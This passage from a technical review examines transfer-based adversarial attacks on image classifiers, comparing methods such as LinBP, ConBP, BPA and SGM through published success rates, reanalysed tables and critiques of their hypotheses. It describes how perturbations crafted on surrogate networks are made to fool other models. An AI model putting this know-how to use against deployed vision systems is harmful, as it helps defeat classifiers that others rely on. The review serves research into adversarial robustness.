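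A larger budget didn't help LinBP's targeted attacks on the surrogate itself, Inception v3, where the success rate was 4.04% at ε = 4/255, 6.08% at 8/255 and 4.26% at 16/255. The modified gradient therefore seems to point in the wrong direction for this task. In untargeted attacks at 16/255, however, LinBP fooled Inception v3 on 99.98% of images and raised the average success rate on the victim models from 44.11% to 87.32%. A rough direction may be enough for an untargeted attack, which only has to move the image out of its correct class, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular class out of 1,000.

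ResNet-50 may have fared better because its skip connections and LinBP's rescaling limit the influence of the modified gates. Inception v3 has no such skip connections, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Targeted LinBP worked much better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With VGG-19 as the source model and ε = 16/255, it raised the average success rate on the victim models from 63.85% to 90.42%. With ResNet-18 as the source, the average rose only from 60.82% to 65.30%. Success fell from 84.34% to 73.14% on the wide ResNet and also fell on DenseNet and ResNeXt, but it rose on VGG-19, PyramidNet and GDAS, a network whose design was found by automated search.

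### ConBP on VGG-19

Zhang and colleagues presented ConBP at a computer-vision workshop in 2021, with much smaller experiments. To avoid the question of rescaling, they started with VGG-19, which has no residual branches. They applied LinBP and ConBP to between one and fifteen of the network's later ReLUs and ran I-FGSM on ImageNet images. They don't state the budget for this experiment. With exact gates, the average over six victim models was 37.66%.

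| ReLUs changed | LinBP, average on victims | ConBP, average on victims | LinBP, success on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% | 37.00% | 100% |
| 3 | 46.67% | 41.64% | 100% |
| 5 | 42.16% | 43.0% | 100% |
| 7 | 43.00% | 45.83% | 93% |
| 9 | 23.68% | 46.33% | 92% |
| 11 | 24.68% | 46.14% | 77% |
| 13 | 17.83% | 49.83% | 79% |
| 15 | 17.5% | 54.64% | 66% |

LinBP transfers best with three ReLUs changed and drops well below the baseline from nine onwards. ConBP keeps improving as more are changed, apart from a negligible dip at eleven, and does best at fifteen. It also fools the surrogate on every image at every setting, whereas LinBP fails on a third of them at fifteen. These failures show that LinBP's gradient no longer describes even the surrogate well at that depth, which explains its poor transfer.

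All of these success rates on individual networks are whole percentages, as are the paper's other results except for one row of ILA figures, which matches a row in Guo and colleagues' table to the second decimal. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many test images they used, but whole percentages suggest about 100. With 100 images, a single rate near 50% would have a standard error of about five points. Averaging over victims reduces this error only partly, because all victims are tested on the same perturbed images. LinBP's five-point lead at three ReLUs could therefore be chance, but ConBP's 37-point lead at fifteen is too large to be.

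### Whether smoothness is the cause

Zhang and colleagues compared ConBP with LinBP to test the linearity hypothesis. If ConBP improved transfer less than LinBP, or not at all, linearity would explain at least part of LinBP's gain. Otherwise, the gain would be due to the continuity of the replacement derivative. They concluded that a continuous derivative is enough to improve transfer, whether or not it is linear.

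The VGG-19 results support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. With one or three ReLUs changed, ConBP did worse than LinBP, which is evidence for linearity by the paper's criterion. The larger problem is that LinBP reaches less than half the baseline with fifteen ReLUs changed. Its gate is constant, and therefore smooth, so it would beat the exact gradient if a continuous gate were enough.

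Unlike LinBP, ConBP has a gate that still depends on the unit's input. With β = 0.5, this dependence looks weak at a single ReLU, where the gate rises only from 0.44 to 0.56 as the input goes from −0.5 to 0.5. For small inputs, ConBP is therefore close to LinBP with a gate of one half.

But the gates multiply along each path from the output back to the image. ConBP's gate at an input of +1 is 1.65 times its gate at −1. After three layers, ConBP therefore gives a path on which every modified unit has input +1 about 4.5 times (1.65³) the weight of a path on which every one has input −1. After fifteen layers, the ratio is about 1,800 (1.65¹⁵). LinBP gives both paths the same weight at any depth, while the exact gradient gives the second path none.

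This would explain why the two methods give similar results when they change few ReLUs but very different results when they change many. Over many layers, ConBP strongly favours paths through active units but still lets some gradient through inactive ones. If this explanation is right, ConBP stays effective over many layers because its gate still depends on the input, and the experiment doesn't show whether smoothness also helps.

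### The scale of residual branches

A difference in gradient size also complicates the comparison on ResNet-50. ConBP's gate at β = 0.5 is around one half for small inputs, so its branch gradient, without rescaling, is roughly half as large as LinBP's. A larger share of the gradient then flows through the skip connection, and the success of SGM suggests that this alone can improve transfer.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' averages over five victims, with and without the rescaling.

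| Method | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 32.0% | 38.2% | 57.2% |
| LinBP, no rescaling | 31.0% | 45.8% | 72.8% |
| ConBP, no rescaling | 59.6% | 75.2% | 91.6% |
| LinBP, rescaled | 56.4% | 73.4% | 93.4% |
| ConBP, rescaled | 66.4% | 82.4% | 96.8% |

At ε = 0.05, ConBP leads LinBP by 29.4 points without rescaling and by 9.0 points with it (calculated). Rescaling, which gives both methods branch gradients of the same size, therefore removes about two thirds of the lead. It added 27.6 points to LinBP and 7.2 to ConBP (calculated), so most of the original gap came from LinBP's poor performance without rescaling.

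A NeurIPS reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper had asked for the same check on LinBP, with α fixed at 1. At ε = 0.1, the average fell from 96.89% to 81.36%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop at that budget, from 93.4% to 72.8%.

Guo and colleagues' runs with SGM give some idea of what halving the branch does by itself. When they multiplied the branch gradient in rescaled LinBP by a further 0.5 at ε = 0.05, the average rose from 75.53% to 78.88%. This 3.35-point gain is much smaller than 29.4 points, but LinBP's rescaling had already reduced the branch to the exact size. A more direct control would be LinBP with a constant gate of 0.5 and no rescaling, which would match ConBP's approximate scale while ignoring the units' inputs. Zhang and colleagues didn't report such a run.

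The remaining 9.0 points are better evidence for ConBP, since rescaling removes the difference in size. In the rescaled runs, ConBP beat LinBP in 13 of the 15 combinations of victim and budget and tied in the other two. These comparisons probably share the same hundred or so images, so they are not independent. ConBP's lead also shrinks when both methods feed into ILA. At ε = 0.05, ILA reached 86.2% with ConBP and 83.8% with LinBP.

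Wang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for a smooth gate when they changed only the ReLU derivatives in ResNet-50 and attacked with PGD. BPA's gate beat LinBP's on all nine victim models, by a calculated 0.8 to 3.5 points. They concluded that making the surrogate more linear helps only up to a point. Like ConBP's result, theirs favors a smooth gate, but BPA's gate differs from LinBP's in shape as well as smoothness, so smoothness may not explain the whole advantage.

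### What a sweep over β would settle

Varying β would separate some of these explanations, because every finite, positive β gives a continuous gate. At β = 10, the gate is almost as sharp as ReLU's, reaching 0.73 at an input of 0.1, compared with 0.51 at β = 0.5. If removing the jump at zero improves transfer, a gate this sharp should produce much of the gain. If the benefit comes from letting gradient through units well below their threshold, success should grow only as β becomes small and the gate widens.

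Zhang and colleagues report results for no value of β other than 0.5, which they state only for VGG-19. But their VGG-19 table implicitly includes both ends of the range, because the exact gate corresponds to very large β and LinBP to β near zero.

| ReLUs changed | Very large β (exact gate) | β = 0.5 | β near zero (LinBP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.66% | 41.64% | 46.67% |
| 15 | 37.66% | 54.64% | 17.5% |

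When the attacker changes three ReLUs, transfer improves all the way to the linear limit, but with fifteen it is best at an intermediate β. So the best degree of linearity seems to depend on how many layers the attacker changes, though the ordering at three ReLUs is based on differences of about five points. The missing results for β between 0.5 and infinity would show whether a sharp but continuous gate already helps.

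On a residual surrogate, the attacker would have to rescale the branch gradients at each value of β, because β also changes their size. Otherwise the sweep would mix the effect of the gate's shape with the effect of the share of gradient that passes through the skip connections.

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* describes a related attack, Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, which smooths the activation function of an ordinary trained network and reduces the influence of its later layers. The goal is to align the perturbation with directions that make the image less probable under the distribution of real data. The reported gains over earlier methods come from both changes together, so they don't isolate the effect of smoothing.

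## Attack experiments on lost gradient: masking, restoring and max-pooling

Wang and colleagues argue that modified derivatives help because they reduce gradient truncation. ReLU and max-pooling multiply many gradient entries by zero, which they argue makes the gradient at the image a worse guide to raising the loss. On this view, LinBP works because it restores lost gradient, and a smoother rule can restore it more accurately. Xu and colleagues interpret the LinBP results similarly, crediting Guo and colleagues with showing that ReLU's sparse gradients harm transfer.

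Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 ImageNet images at ε = 8/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten steps of 1.6/255. Six of the nine target models had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception-ResNet-v2, DenseNet, MobileNet v2, PNASNet and SENet. The other three, two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2, had ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples generated using several models to the training data.

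The first of three tests set random entries of the gradient to zero between the second and third of the network's four groups of residual blocks. The second changed random zeros in the derivative of ReLU to ones, and the third did the same for max-pooling. The table gives averages over the nine victim models, calculated from the paper's appendix. The appendix doesn't name the attack, but its starting values match those for MI-FGSM.

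| Probability of change | Gradient entries set to 0 | ReLU zeros set to 1 | Max-pooling zeros set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.1 | 26.6% | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.3 | 26.2% | 31.1% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.2% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| 0.9 | 20.1% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 32.3% | 26.0% |

### Deleting gradient at random

Success rates fall only slightly in the masking test, though Wang and colleagues take the fall as support for their hypothesis. Deleting half the entries lowers success on Inception v3 from 26.38% to 24.94%, and deleting 90% lowers it only to 20.22%. The effect is probably real, because success drops on all nine victim models when half the entries are deleted. But if success depended on the amount of gradient lost, deleting half should lower it by far more than a point or two.

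Random deletion also differs from what ReLU does. If each entry survives with probability 0.5, regardless of its value, the masked gradient is on average half the original. The gradient at the image is also halved on average, because the rest of the backward pass is linear in the masked gradient. Taking the sign removes this factor of one half. The mask therefore adds noise without changing the average direction, and an attack with ten steps and momentum can average out some of that noise. ReLU's zeros always fall on the units that are inactive for the current image, so computing the gradient repeatedly at the same image would not average them out.

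The mask also deletes correct information, whereas ReLU's zeros are the correct derivatives of inactive units. Under any theory of transfer, we would expect damaging an attack's gradient to make the attack worse.

With every entry deleted, no gradient reaches the image, so the attack presumably leaves it unchanged. The two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 still misclassify 3.76% and 4.30% of the images. These are probably errors on clean images, in which case a few percentage points of every success rate against these models are not due to the attack.

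SGM, which Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), fits awkwardly with a simple version of the truncation hypothesis because it deliberately weakens part of the gradient. Wang and colleagues set its constant to 0.5, and with PGD it raised the average success rate from 17.6% to 26.3%. Combining SGM with BPA gave 44.5%, compared with 37.1% for BPA alone (all calculated). SGM shrinks entries instead of setting them to zero, so it doesn't contradict the hypothesis outright, but these results do mean that the balance between paths can matter more than how much gradient gets through.

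### Restoring ReLU's zeros

The restoring test on ReLU is better evidence because it directly changes the zeros in the derivative that are thought to weaken transfer. Changing half of them to ones raises the success rate on Inception v3 from 26.38% to 31.86%, and changing all of them raises it only to 32.00%. Wang and colleagues write that the attacks do best when the derivative consists entirely of ones, but in the appendix the average success rate across nine victim models is level once the probability of changing each zero reaches 0.5.

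At that probability, a closed unit has an average gate of 0.5 and an open one a gate of 1. The backward pass is still clearly nonlinear, and making it fully linear doesn't improve transfer. Transfer seems to require some gradient from closed units, but they don't seem to need as much weight as open ones. This fits ConBP's results on VGG-19, where gates that favoured active units worked better than a constant gate over many layers. The half-restored gates are also random, which doesn't visibly reduce transfer.

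Wang and colleagues say that the fully restored case corresponds to LinBP, but in their own MI-FGSM results, LinBP averages 35.8% and the fully restored case 32.3% (calculated). LinBP's rescaling of the residual branches could explain the difference, since earlier experiments found that LinBP transfers much less well without it.

### Restoring the zeros of max-pooling

With max-pooling, by contrast, the average success rate peaks when Wang and colleagues change 20% to 30% of the zeros, then declines. When they change all the zeros, it is 25.96%, slightly below the 26.67% with none changed (calculated). They write in the paper's text that success stays above that of ordinary backpropagation throughout, but the appendix contradicts this for the average.

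Full replacement weakens the attack on victims with ordinary training but gives the highest average success on adversarially trained ones. On the six ordinary victims, average success rises from 33.5% to 37.7% at a probability of 0.2, then falls to 29.8% at full replacement. On the three adversarially trained victims, it rises from 13.0% to 16.8% and then to 18.2% at the same settings (all averages calculated).

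The decline makes sense given the size of the windows. ResNet-50's pooling layer has nine values per window, so a replacement probability of 0.3 gives the eight smaller values, on average, 2.4 times as much gradient in total as the largest one. At full replacement, they get eight times as much. The random rule also treats values just below the maximum the same as values far below it, even though only the former are likely to become the maximum after a small change to the image.

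BPA's softmax rule does distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues compared it with random replacement at a probability of 0.3, using PGD and changing only the pooling layer. Random replacement left the average at 17.6%, while the softmax rule raised it to 21.7% (calculated). The 4-point gain from random replacement under MI-FGSM thus disappears under PGD. Perhaps momentum averages out the noise that random replacement adds, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Either way, replacing zeros in the gradient is not enough to improve transfer, and it matters which positions receive the gradient.

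### How much of BPA's lead comes from one layer

Wang and colleagues compared the full BPA with SGM, LinBP and Ghost, a method that attacks many randomly altered copies of the surrogate. BPA had the highest average with each of the five attacks. Its lead over the next best method was 7.84 points with PGD, 11.19 with MI-FGSM and 9.17 with ILA. The lead was smaller with VMI-FGSM (5.08 points) and SSA (2.25), which already average many gradients per step. SSA alters the image's frequency content before each gradient computation. At a budget of 16/255, PGD averaged 66.1% with BPA and 55.0% with LinBP (calculated).

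The breakdown of the method shows where the lead comes from. The averages are again calculated over nine victims.

| Change to the backward pass | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| LinBP | 29.3% | 35.8% |
| SiLU gate only | 31.0% | 40.1% |
| Softmax pooling only | 21.7% | 34.4% |
| Both (BPA) | 37.1% | 47.0% |

With PGD, replacing LinBP's gate with SiLU's adds only 1.7 points. Also changing ResNet-50's single max-pooling layer, which LinBP leaves alone, adds another 6.1, or over three quarters of BPA's lead over LinBP. With MI-FGSM, the SiLU gate adds 4.3 points and the pooling change adds 6.9. BPA's headline results are therefore misleading as a comparison between a linear and a smooth gate, because most of the difference comes from the pooling change.

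Runs that combine LinBP with BPA complicate the picture further:

| Surrogate and attack | LinBP | LinBP with BPA | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 29.3% | 42.5% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 35.8% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| VGG-19, PGD | 15.0% | 23.4% | 29.3% |
| VGG-19, MI-FGSM | 20.7% | 32.2% | 37.4% |

These averages are also calculated. For ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM, they give a gain over LinBP of 14.2 points, although the paper's text gives 20.94.

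The paper doesn't explain how two rules for the same ReLU can apply together. The simplest reading is that the combination uses linear gates with softmax pooling. At least some of its gates on VGG-19 are probably LinBP's, because it scores about 5 to 6 points lower than BPA there. If it used BPA's gates and took only the rescaling from LinBP, it would be identical to BPA on VGG-19, which has no residual branches to rescale.

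If that reading also holds for ResNet-50, a linear gate with rescaling and softmax pooling transfers 5.4 points better than the full BPA under PGD. With the same pooling rule, the SiLU gate would then be better than the linear gate on VGG-19 but worse on ResNet-50. Running BPA's gates with LinBP's rescaling would help settle this.

### Why a single pooling layer might matter

ResNet-50's max-pooling layer comes before the first residual block, and no skip connection bypasses it, so the entire gradient must pass through it to reach the image. By contrast, if a ReLU inside a residual branch blocks the gradient there, some can still flow through the skip connection.

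Research on explaining image classifiers suggests another reason. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) studied why the input gradient looks so noisy when used as a map of which pixels matter to a classifier. They measured how much of the gradient lies in high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. In a ResNet-50 variant with several pooling layers, that share jumped at each max-pooling layer, and the gradients had a visible checkerboard pattern. The jumps also appeared in an untrained network, so they come from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced them. VGG-16, an older network, behaved similarly.

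Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how a small change to the image would affect the network's output. The predictions were nearly as accurate as with the full gradient. If much of the high-frequency part carries little information even about the surrogate, an attack that follows it uses part of its perturbation budget on pixel changes that are unlikely to help against a victim model. They ran no attacks, so the link to transfer is a conjecture.

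The restoring test supports this explanation only for the adversarially trained victims. Replacing every zero in a pooling window with a one gives all nine positions the same gradient, as average pooling does, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the direction of the step. This should remove the most high-frequency noise, but it lowers success on the ordinary victims. Information about which value in the window was largest evidently helps attacks on them.

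The temperature sweep supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues ran BPA with MI-FGSM at values of t from 0, where all positions in a window get equal shares of the gradient, to 15. Success was lowest at t = 0, rose with t and levelled off at around 10, the value they then adopted. They note that even t = 0 beat unmodified MI-FGSM, but those runs also used the SiLU gate, which by itself raises the average from 26.9% to 40.1%, so the result doesn't show that equal shares help. Full replacement in the restoring test, which is nearly the same rule without the SiLU gate, suggests that they don't help on ordinary victims.

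The curve must also fall eventually, at least to the level of the SiLU gate alone, because a very large t restores hard max-pooling. The sweep stops before this happens. The useful range of t appears to be where the largest value keeps most of the gradient and close runners-up get some.

A similar sweep tested how many ReLUs BPA should change. Changing only the last one improved transfer considerably, and changing more helped further on most victim models, though success fell slightly on a few, such as PNASNet. Wang and colleagues chose the last eight residual blocks, as in LinBP. BPA tolerates changes to many layers, as ConBP does, whereas LinBP collapsed on VGG-19.

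### VGG-19 and a discrepancy over LinBP

VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers and no skip connections, so the truncation hypothesis predicts a large benefit from BPA, which Wang and colleagues found. With PGD on ImageNet, BPA raised the average attack success rate from 14.1% to 29.3%, while LinBP raised it only to 15.0%. With MI-FGSM, BPA raised it from 20.8% to 37.4%, and LinBP made no difference (all calculated). There are no separate runs for the two parts of BPA on this network. If the combined runs used linear gates with softmax pooling, the pooling rule added about 8 points to LinBP under PGD, and changing from linear to SiLU gates added about 6 more.

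LinBP's failure here conflicts with the results that Guo and colleagues reported for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The two papers used almost the same budget and the same five victims, and their baselines agree closely:

| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, average of five victims | Unmodified | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, I-FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 51.5% | 78.4% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 52.4% | 54.1% | 59.1% |

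LinBP gained 27 points in the first paper and less than 2 in the second. BPA's 59.1% in the second paper is 19 points below LinBP's result in the first, though it looks like a clear win within the second paper's comparison.

Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues normally ran ten for untargeted attacks, and LinBP benefits from more steps. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a single LinBP step gained about 16 points on the wide ResNet in Guo and colleagues' tests. The choice of layers is a likelier cause. Wang and colleagues don't state which of VGG-19's ReLUs they changed for LinBP, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests on this network, LinBP made transfer worse when it changed too many ReLUs. Differences between the two trained copies of VGG-19 may also have contributed.

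BPA's large lead over LinBP on VGG-19 is weak evidence about linear gates until someone repeats the comparison with LinBP at its best position. BPA's gain over unmodified backpropagation doesn't depend on how well LinBP was set up, so it remains good evidence that BPA works on this network.

### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues ran 300 steps and raised the chosen class's logit, its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Earlier work had found that this simple objective does better than most more expensive methods. The calculated averages over nine victims at ε = 8/255 were:

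| Surrogate and attack | Unmodified | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 1.3% | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 0.6% | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| VGG-19, PGD | 2.1% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| VGG-19, MI-FGSM | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

BPA's relative gains are large, but most attacks still fail to make the victim predict the chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the highest success rate on any victim was 23.76%, on DenseNet. No attack from either surrogate exceeded 3% on an adversarially trained victim. Momentum raised untargeted success but lowered targeted success for every method in the table.

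PGD on VGG-19 did slightly worse with LinBP than with no modification. Wang and colleagues suggest that LinBP's gradient is too imprecise on a network without skip connections. Guo and colleagues' targeted results on Inception v3 fit this suggestion, since LinBP rarely reached the chosen class even on the surrogate. But it is also unclear which layers LinBP was applied to in these VGG-19 runs, and a poor choice of layers would have the same effect.

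## Experiments that change the surrogate network itself

LinBP, ConBP and BPA do not change the surrogate's predictions. An attacker can instead change the network itself, for example by removing its ReLUs or replacing them with a smooth function, and then compute the gradient as usual. This gives the exact gradient of the modified network, which is a different classifier from the original surrogate.

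Changing the surrogate network itself tests the linearity hypothesis more directly than LinBP does, because Goodfellow and colleagues made a claim about networks rather than about rules for computing gradients. But the results are harder to interpret, because changing the forward pass also changes the network's accuracy, its decision boundaries and the importance its loss gives to each class. Retraining then changes the weights as well. Any of these changes could increase transfer, and a decrease may only mean that the network has become a bad classifier.

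Changing the surrogate's weights can have a large effect by itself. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), a study of SGM, reports that PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the victim SENet-154 on 17.76% of images, while an attack designed to use adversarially trained surrogates reached 75.16%.

### Deleting ReLUs from VGG-19

Guo and colleagues removed every ReLU from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 that had 93.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Apart from any max-pooling, the upper part of the network then acts as one linear classifier on the features from the lower part. The table gives success rates at ε = 0.03 on the original VGG-19 and on the wide ResNet.

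| Source of the gradient | FGSM, VGG-19 | FGSM, wide ResNet | I-FGSM, VGG-19 | I-FGSM, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 66.68% | 39.52% | 99.96% | 64.32% |
| ReLUs deleted, no retraining | 45.00% | 28.70% | 90.86% | 76.70% |
| ReLUs deleted, best point of fine-tuning | 82.28% | 55.38% | 99.66% | 91.36% |
| LinBP | 92.50% | 55.64% | 100.00% | 91.60% |

The other two victims, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, gave similar results.

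Without retraining, deletion lowers the single-step attack's success rate on the wide ResNet by 10.8 points but raises the iterative attack's by 12.4 (calculated). Guo and colleagues don't explain why the effects are opposite. One possible reason is that FGSM makes its whole change in one step, using the gradient at the original image, where the damaged network may be badly wrong. I-FGSM took 100 steps of 1/255 within a total limit of less than 8/255, so it had many chances to correct its direction.

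The I-FGSM perturbations from the damaged network fool the original VGG-19 less often than before but fool the wide ResNet more often. An attack can therefore transfer better while getting worse at fooling the network that supplied the surrogate's weights.

Comparing deletion with LinBP helps isolate the effect of the forward pass. At the original image, both methods use the exact ReLU gates below the cut and a gate of 1 at every ReLU position above it. Their gradients differ only in ∇_f L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, and in which value is largest in each max-pooling window above the cut. For the usual cross-entropy loss, ∇_f L is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class.

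Suppose the intact network assigns a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. Then ∇_f L is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05), and the attack pushes the image mostly towards dog. If the damaged network assigns 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, ∇_f L is (−0.80, 0.10, 0.70), and the attack pushes the image mostly towards truck. A victim network that assigns the picture a high probability for cat and a small one for dog is probably easier to fool by pushing the image towards dog.

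On the wide ResNet, LinBP beats deletion without retraining by 26.9 points with FGSM and by 14.9 with I-FGSM (calculated). FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so its whole difference must come from the class scores and the pooling windows. Keeping the forward pass intact matters a lot because both depend on it.

Guo and colleagues left out the remaining combination, a linear forward pass with ordinary gates in the backward pass, because they thought it "makes little sense". It probably does make little sense as an attack, but testing it would have shown how much harm the altered forward pass does when the gates stay nonlinear.

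### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Fine-tuning restores the accuracy lost through deletion. From the first epoch onwards, the modified VGG-19 gave more transferable perturbations than the original. With I-FGSM, transferability peaked at around epoch 80, just after a cut in the learning rate, and then declined.

The results for the best fine-tuning epoch are somewhat inflated, because Guo and colleagues chose that epoch by its success on the victim models. They call this impractical and give the results only for reference. LinBP needs no fine-tuning and does about as well, with an average I-FGSM success rate of 91.2% over the three victims, compared with 91.5% for the best epoch (calculated). This difference is too small to matter with 5,000 images.

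Guo and colleagues attribute the later decline to overfitting. As training continues, the network may fit details of the training images that help its own predictions but are of little use to other networks, and the gradient would then reflect those details too. This is plausible, but they don't report any runs with stronger regularisation or more data, either of which should delay the decline if overfitting is the cause.

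Whatever its cause, the decline is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the linearity hypothesis. The same ReLUs are missing at every epoch, so the architecture is equally linear throughout training, but transfer rises and then falls.

In a further run, Guo and colleagues froze the layers below the cut and fine-tuned only the linear layers above it. Transfer improved at first, then fell for longer than in the earlier run and ended below that of the original VGG-19, even though the final network was still more linear. They blame the network's lower capacity to learn, since the frozen layers can't adapt to the missing ReLUs.

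Guo and colleagues trained the same architecture, with no ReLUs in the last two blocks, from a random start. Once training had converged, its adversarial examples transferred about as well as those from the fully fine-tuned network and better than those from the original VGG-19, so the gain doesn't depend on weights inherited from a ReLU network. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the linearity hypothesis, which Guo and colleagues describe as "partially verified".

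Adversarial examples from the network trained from scratch found the original VGG-19 as hard to fool as the other victims. Those from the fine-tuned network fooled it far more easily, presumably because the two networks still had similar weights. Success on VGG-19 is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless the surrogate was initialized independently.

Reduced effective depth could also explain the gain from training without ReLUs. Consecutive linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. The last two blocks contain eight of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers, so removing their ReLUs makes the network much shallower in effect as well as more linear. A shorter VGG with all its ReLUs would be a suitable control, but Guo and colleagues don't report one.

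### Softplus and weaker residual branches

The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA), from *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, uses softplus as its smooth activation function. Zhu, Sun and Li started from the data distribution rather than from linearity. They found that some images fool several models after a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. They suggest that such images lie where training data is sparse, so all models have learned poorly there. If so, moving an image towards less probable regions should make an attack transfer well.

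To tune the smoothing and the weakening of later layers, they measure how well the attack follows this direction. The measure is called AAI, for the alignment between the adversarial attack and the "intrinsic" attack, which follows the data distribution alone. Let u(x) = ∇L/‖∇L‖₂ be the surrogate's loss gradient at image x, scaled to length 1, and let p(x|y) be the probability density of images with label y. Then

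AAI = E[ u(x) · (−∇ₓ log p(x|y)) ]

where E is the average over images and labels from the data. The gradient of log p(x|y) points towards more typical images of the class, so its negative points away from them. A large AAI means that the attack tends to make images less typical. The formula in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* has no minus sign, but the accompanying description, in which a larger value means better alignment with the direction away from the data, requires one.

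Nobody knows p(x|y) for photographs. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the density to the attack direction, and up to a constant that depends only on the data, this gives

AAI = E[ vᵀ ∇ₓ(u(x) · v) ]

where v is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Averaged over v, the bracket equals the divergence of u. To compute the divergence, take the entry of u for each pixel, find how fast it changes as that pixel changes, and add up the results. A positive value means that attacks on neighbouring images push them apart. The attacker can estimate this from the surrogate and a sample of images, without a victim or a second network.

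The second formula also suggests a practical reason to use softplus. The formula requires differentiating a gradient, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps where a gate switches. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute derivatives in code, does not account for these jumps.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and the attack always pushes away from the centre, so u is +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The first formula gives E|x|, which is about 0.80. The second formula uses the derivative of u, which is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so automatic differentiation returns 0. The missing 0.80 is the size of the jump, 2, times the density there, 0.40.

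In a network with many inputs, the attack direction changes gradually with softplus but can jump with ReLU. Automatic differentiation measures the gradual changes but misses the jumps, so estimates for ReLU and softplus surrogates aren't fully comparable. If the estimate rises after smoothing, the attack may be better aligned with the data, or the estimate may just include changes of direction that it missed before.

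Using softplus in the forward pass limits how smooth the function can be. With sharpness β, softplus outputs 0.69/β at z = 0, where ReLU outputs 0. This is 0.07 at β = 10, but 1.39 at ConBP's setting of β = 0.5. If the weights stay fixed, the inputs to every later layer shift upwards, and the shifts can accumulate. ConBP avoids this because it still computes the activations with ReLU.

The other half of IAA, weakening the later layers, resembles SGM but also changes the forward pass. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* proves a link between SGM and AAI for a network with two inputs and one residual block. Under conditions on the block's derivatives, some SGM constant between 0 and 1 gives an AAI at least as high as the unmodified gradient does. The proof doesn't identify the constant, and it covers a network with far fewer inputs than an image classifier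 has.

Zhu, Sun and Li report that IAA improved transfer in every case they tested. It is less clear whether the attack also alters the surrogate's weights. They describe IAA as modifying a given network, whereas *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) describes it as fine-tuning that network. If IAA does fine-tune the network, the new weights are a third possible cause of the gain.

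*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a study of target recognition in radar images, cites SGM and IAA together as showing that the balance between residual branches and skip connections affects both accuracy and transfer. SGM changes only the backward pass, so it can't affect accuracy. Any effect on accuracy has to come from IAA, so IAA's gains may partly reflect different predictions rather than a better way of computing the gradient.

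### Surrogates trained with smooth activations

A cleaner test would train several copies of one architecture with different activation functions, bring them to the same accuracy, and compare how well attacks on them transfer. Besides ReLU, softplus and SiLU, the obvious candidates are two other common functions:

- ELU, the exponential linear unit, outputs z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones.
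- GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, outputs z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A brief search turned up no such comparison. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest substitute. This benchmark uses ten networks as surrogates, including ResNet-50, which has ReLUs, and several vision transformers, which normally use GELU. For attacks that modify the gradient computation, transformers were generally better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks. But transformers also differ from ResNet-50 in their training and in how they process the image, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of GELU.

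Other researchers have made surrogates smoother by changing their weights instead of their activation functions. *LRS* (2023) retrains the surrogate with a penalty on how sharply its loss changes, and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* adjusts the weights during the attack. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradient to the victim's both correlate strongly with transfer success. A comparison of activation functions would have to measure both properties to explain any difference in transfer.

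A GELU surrogate might transfer best to GELU victims simply because the two networks are alike, so the test set should contain victims with each type of activation.

### Smooth Adversarial Training

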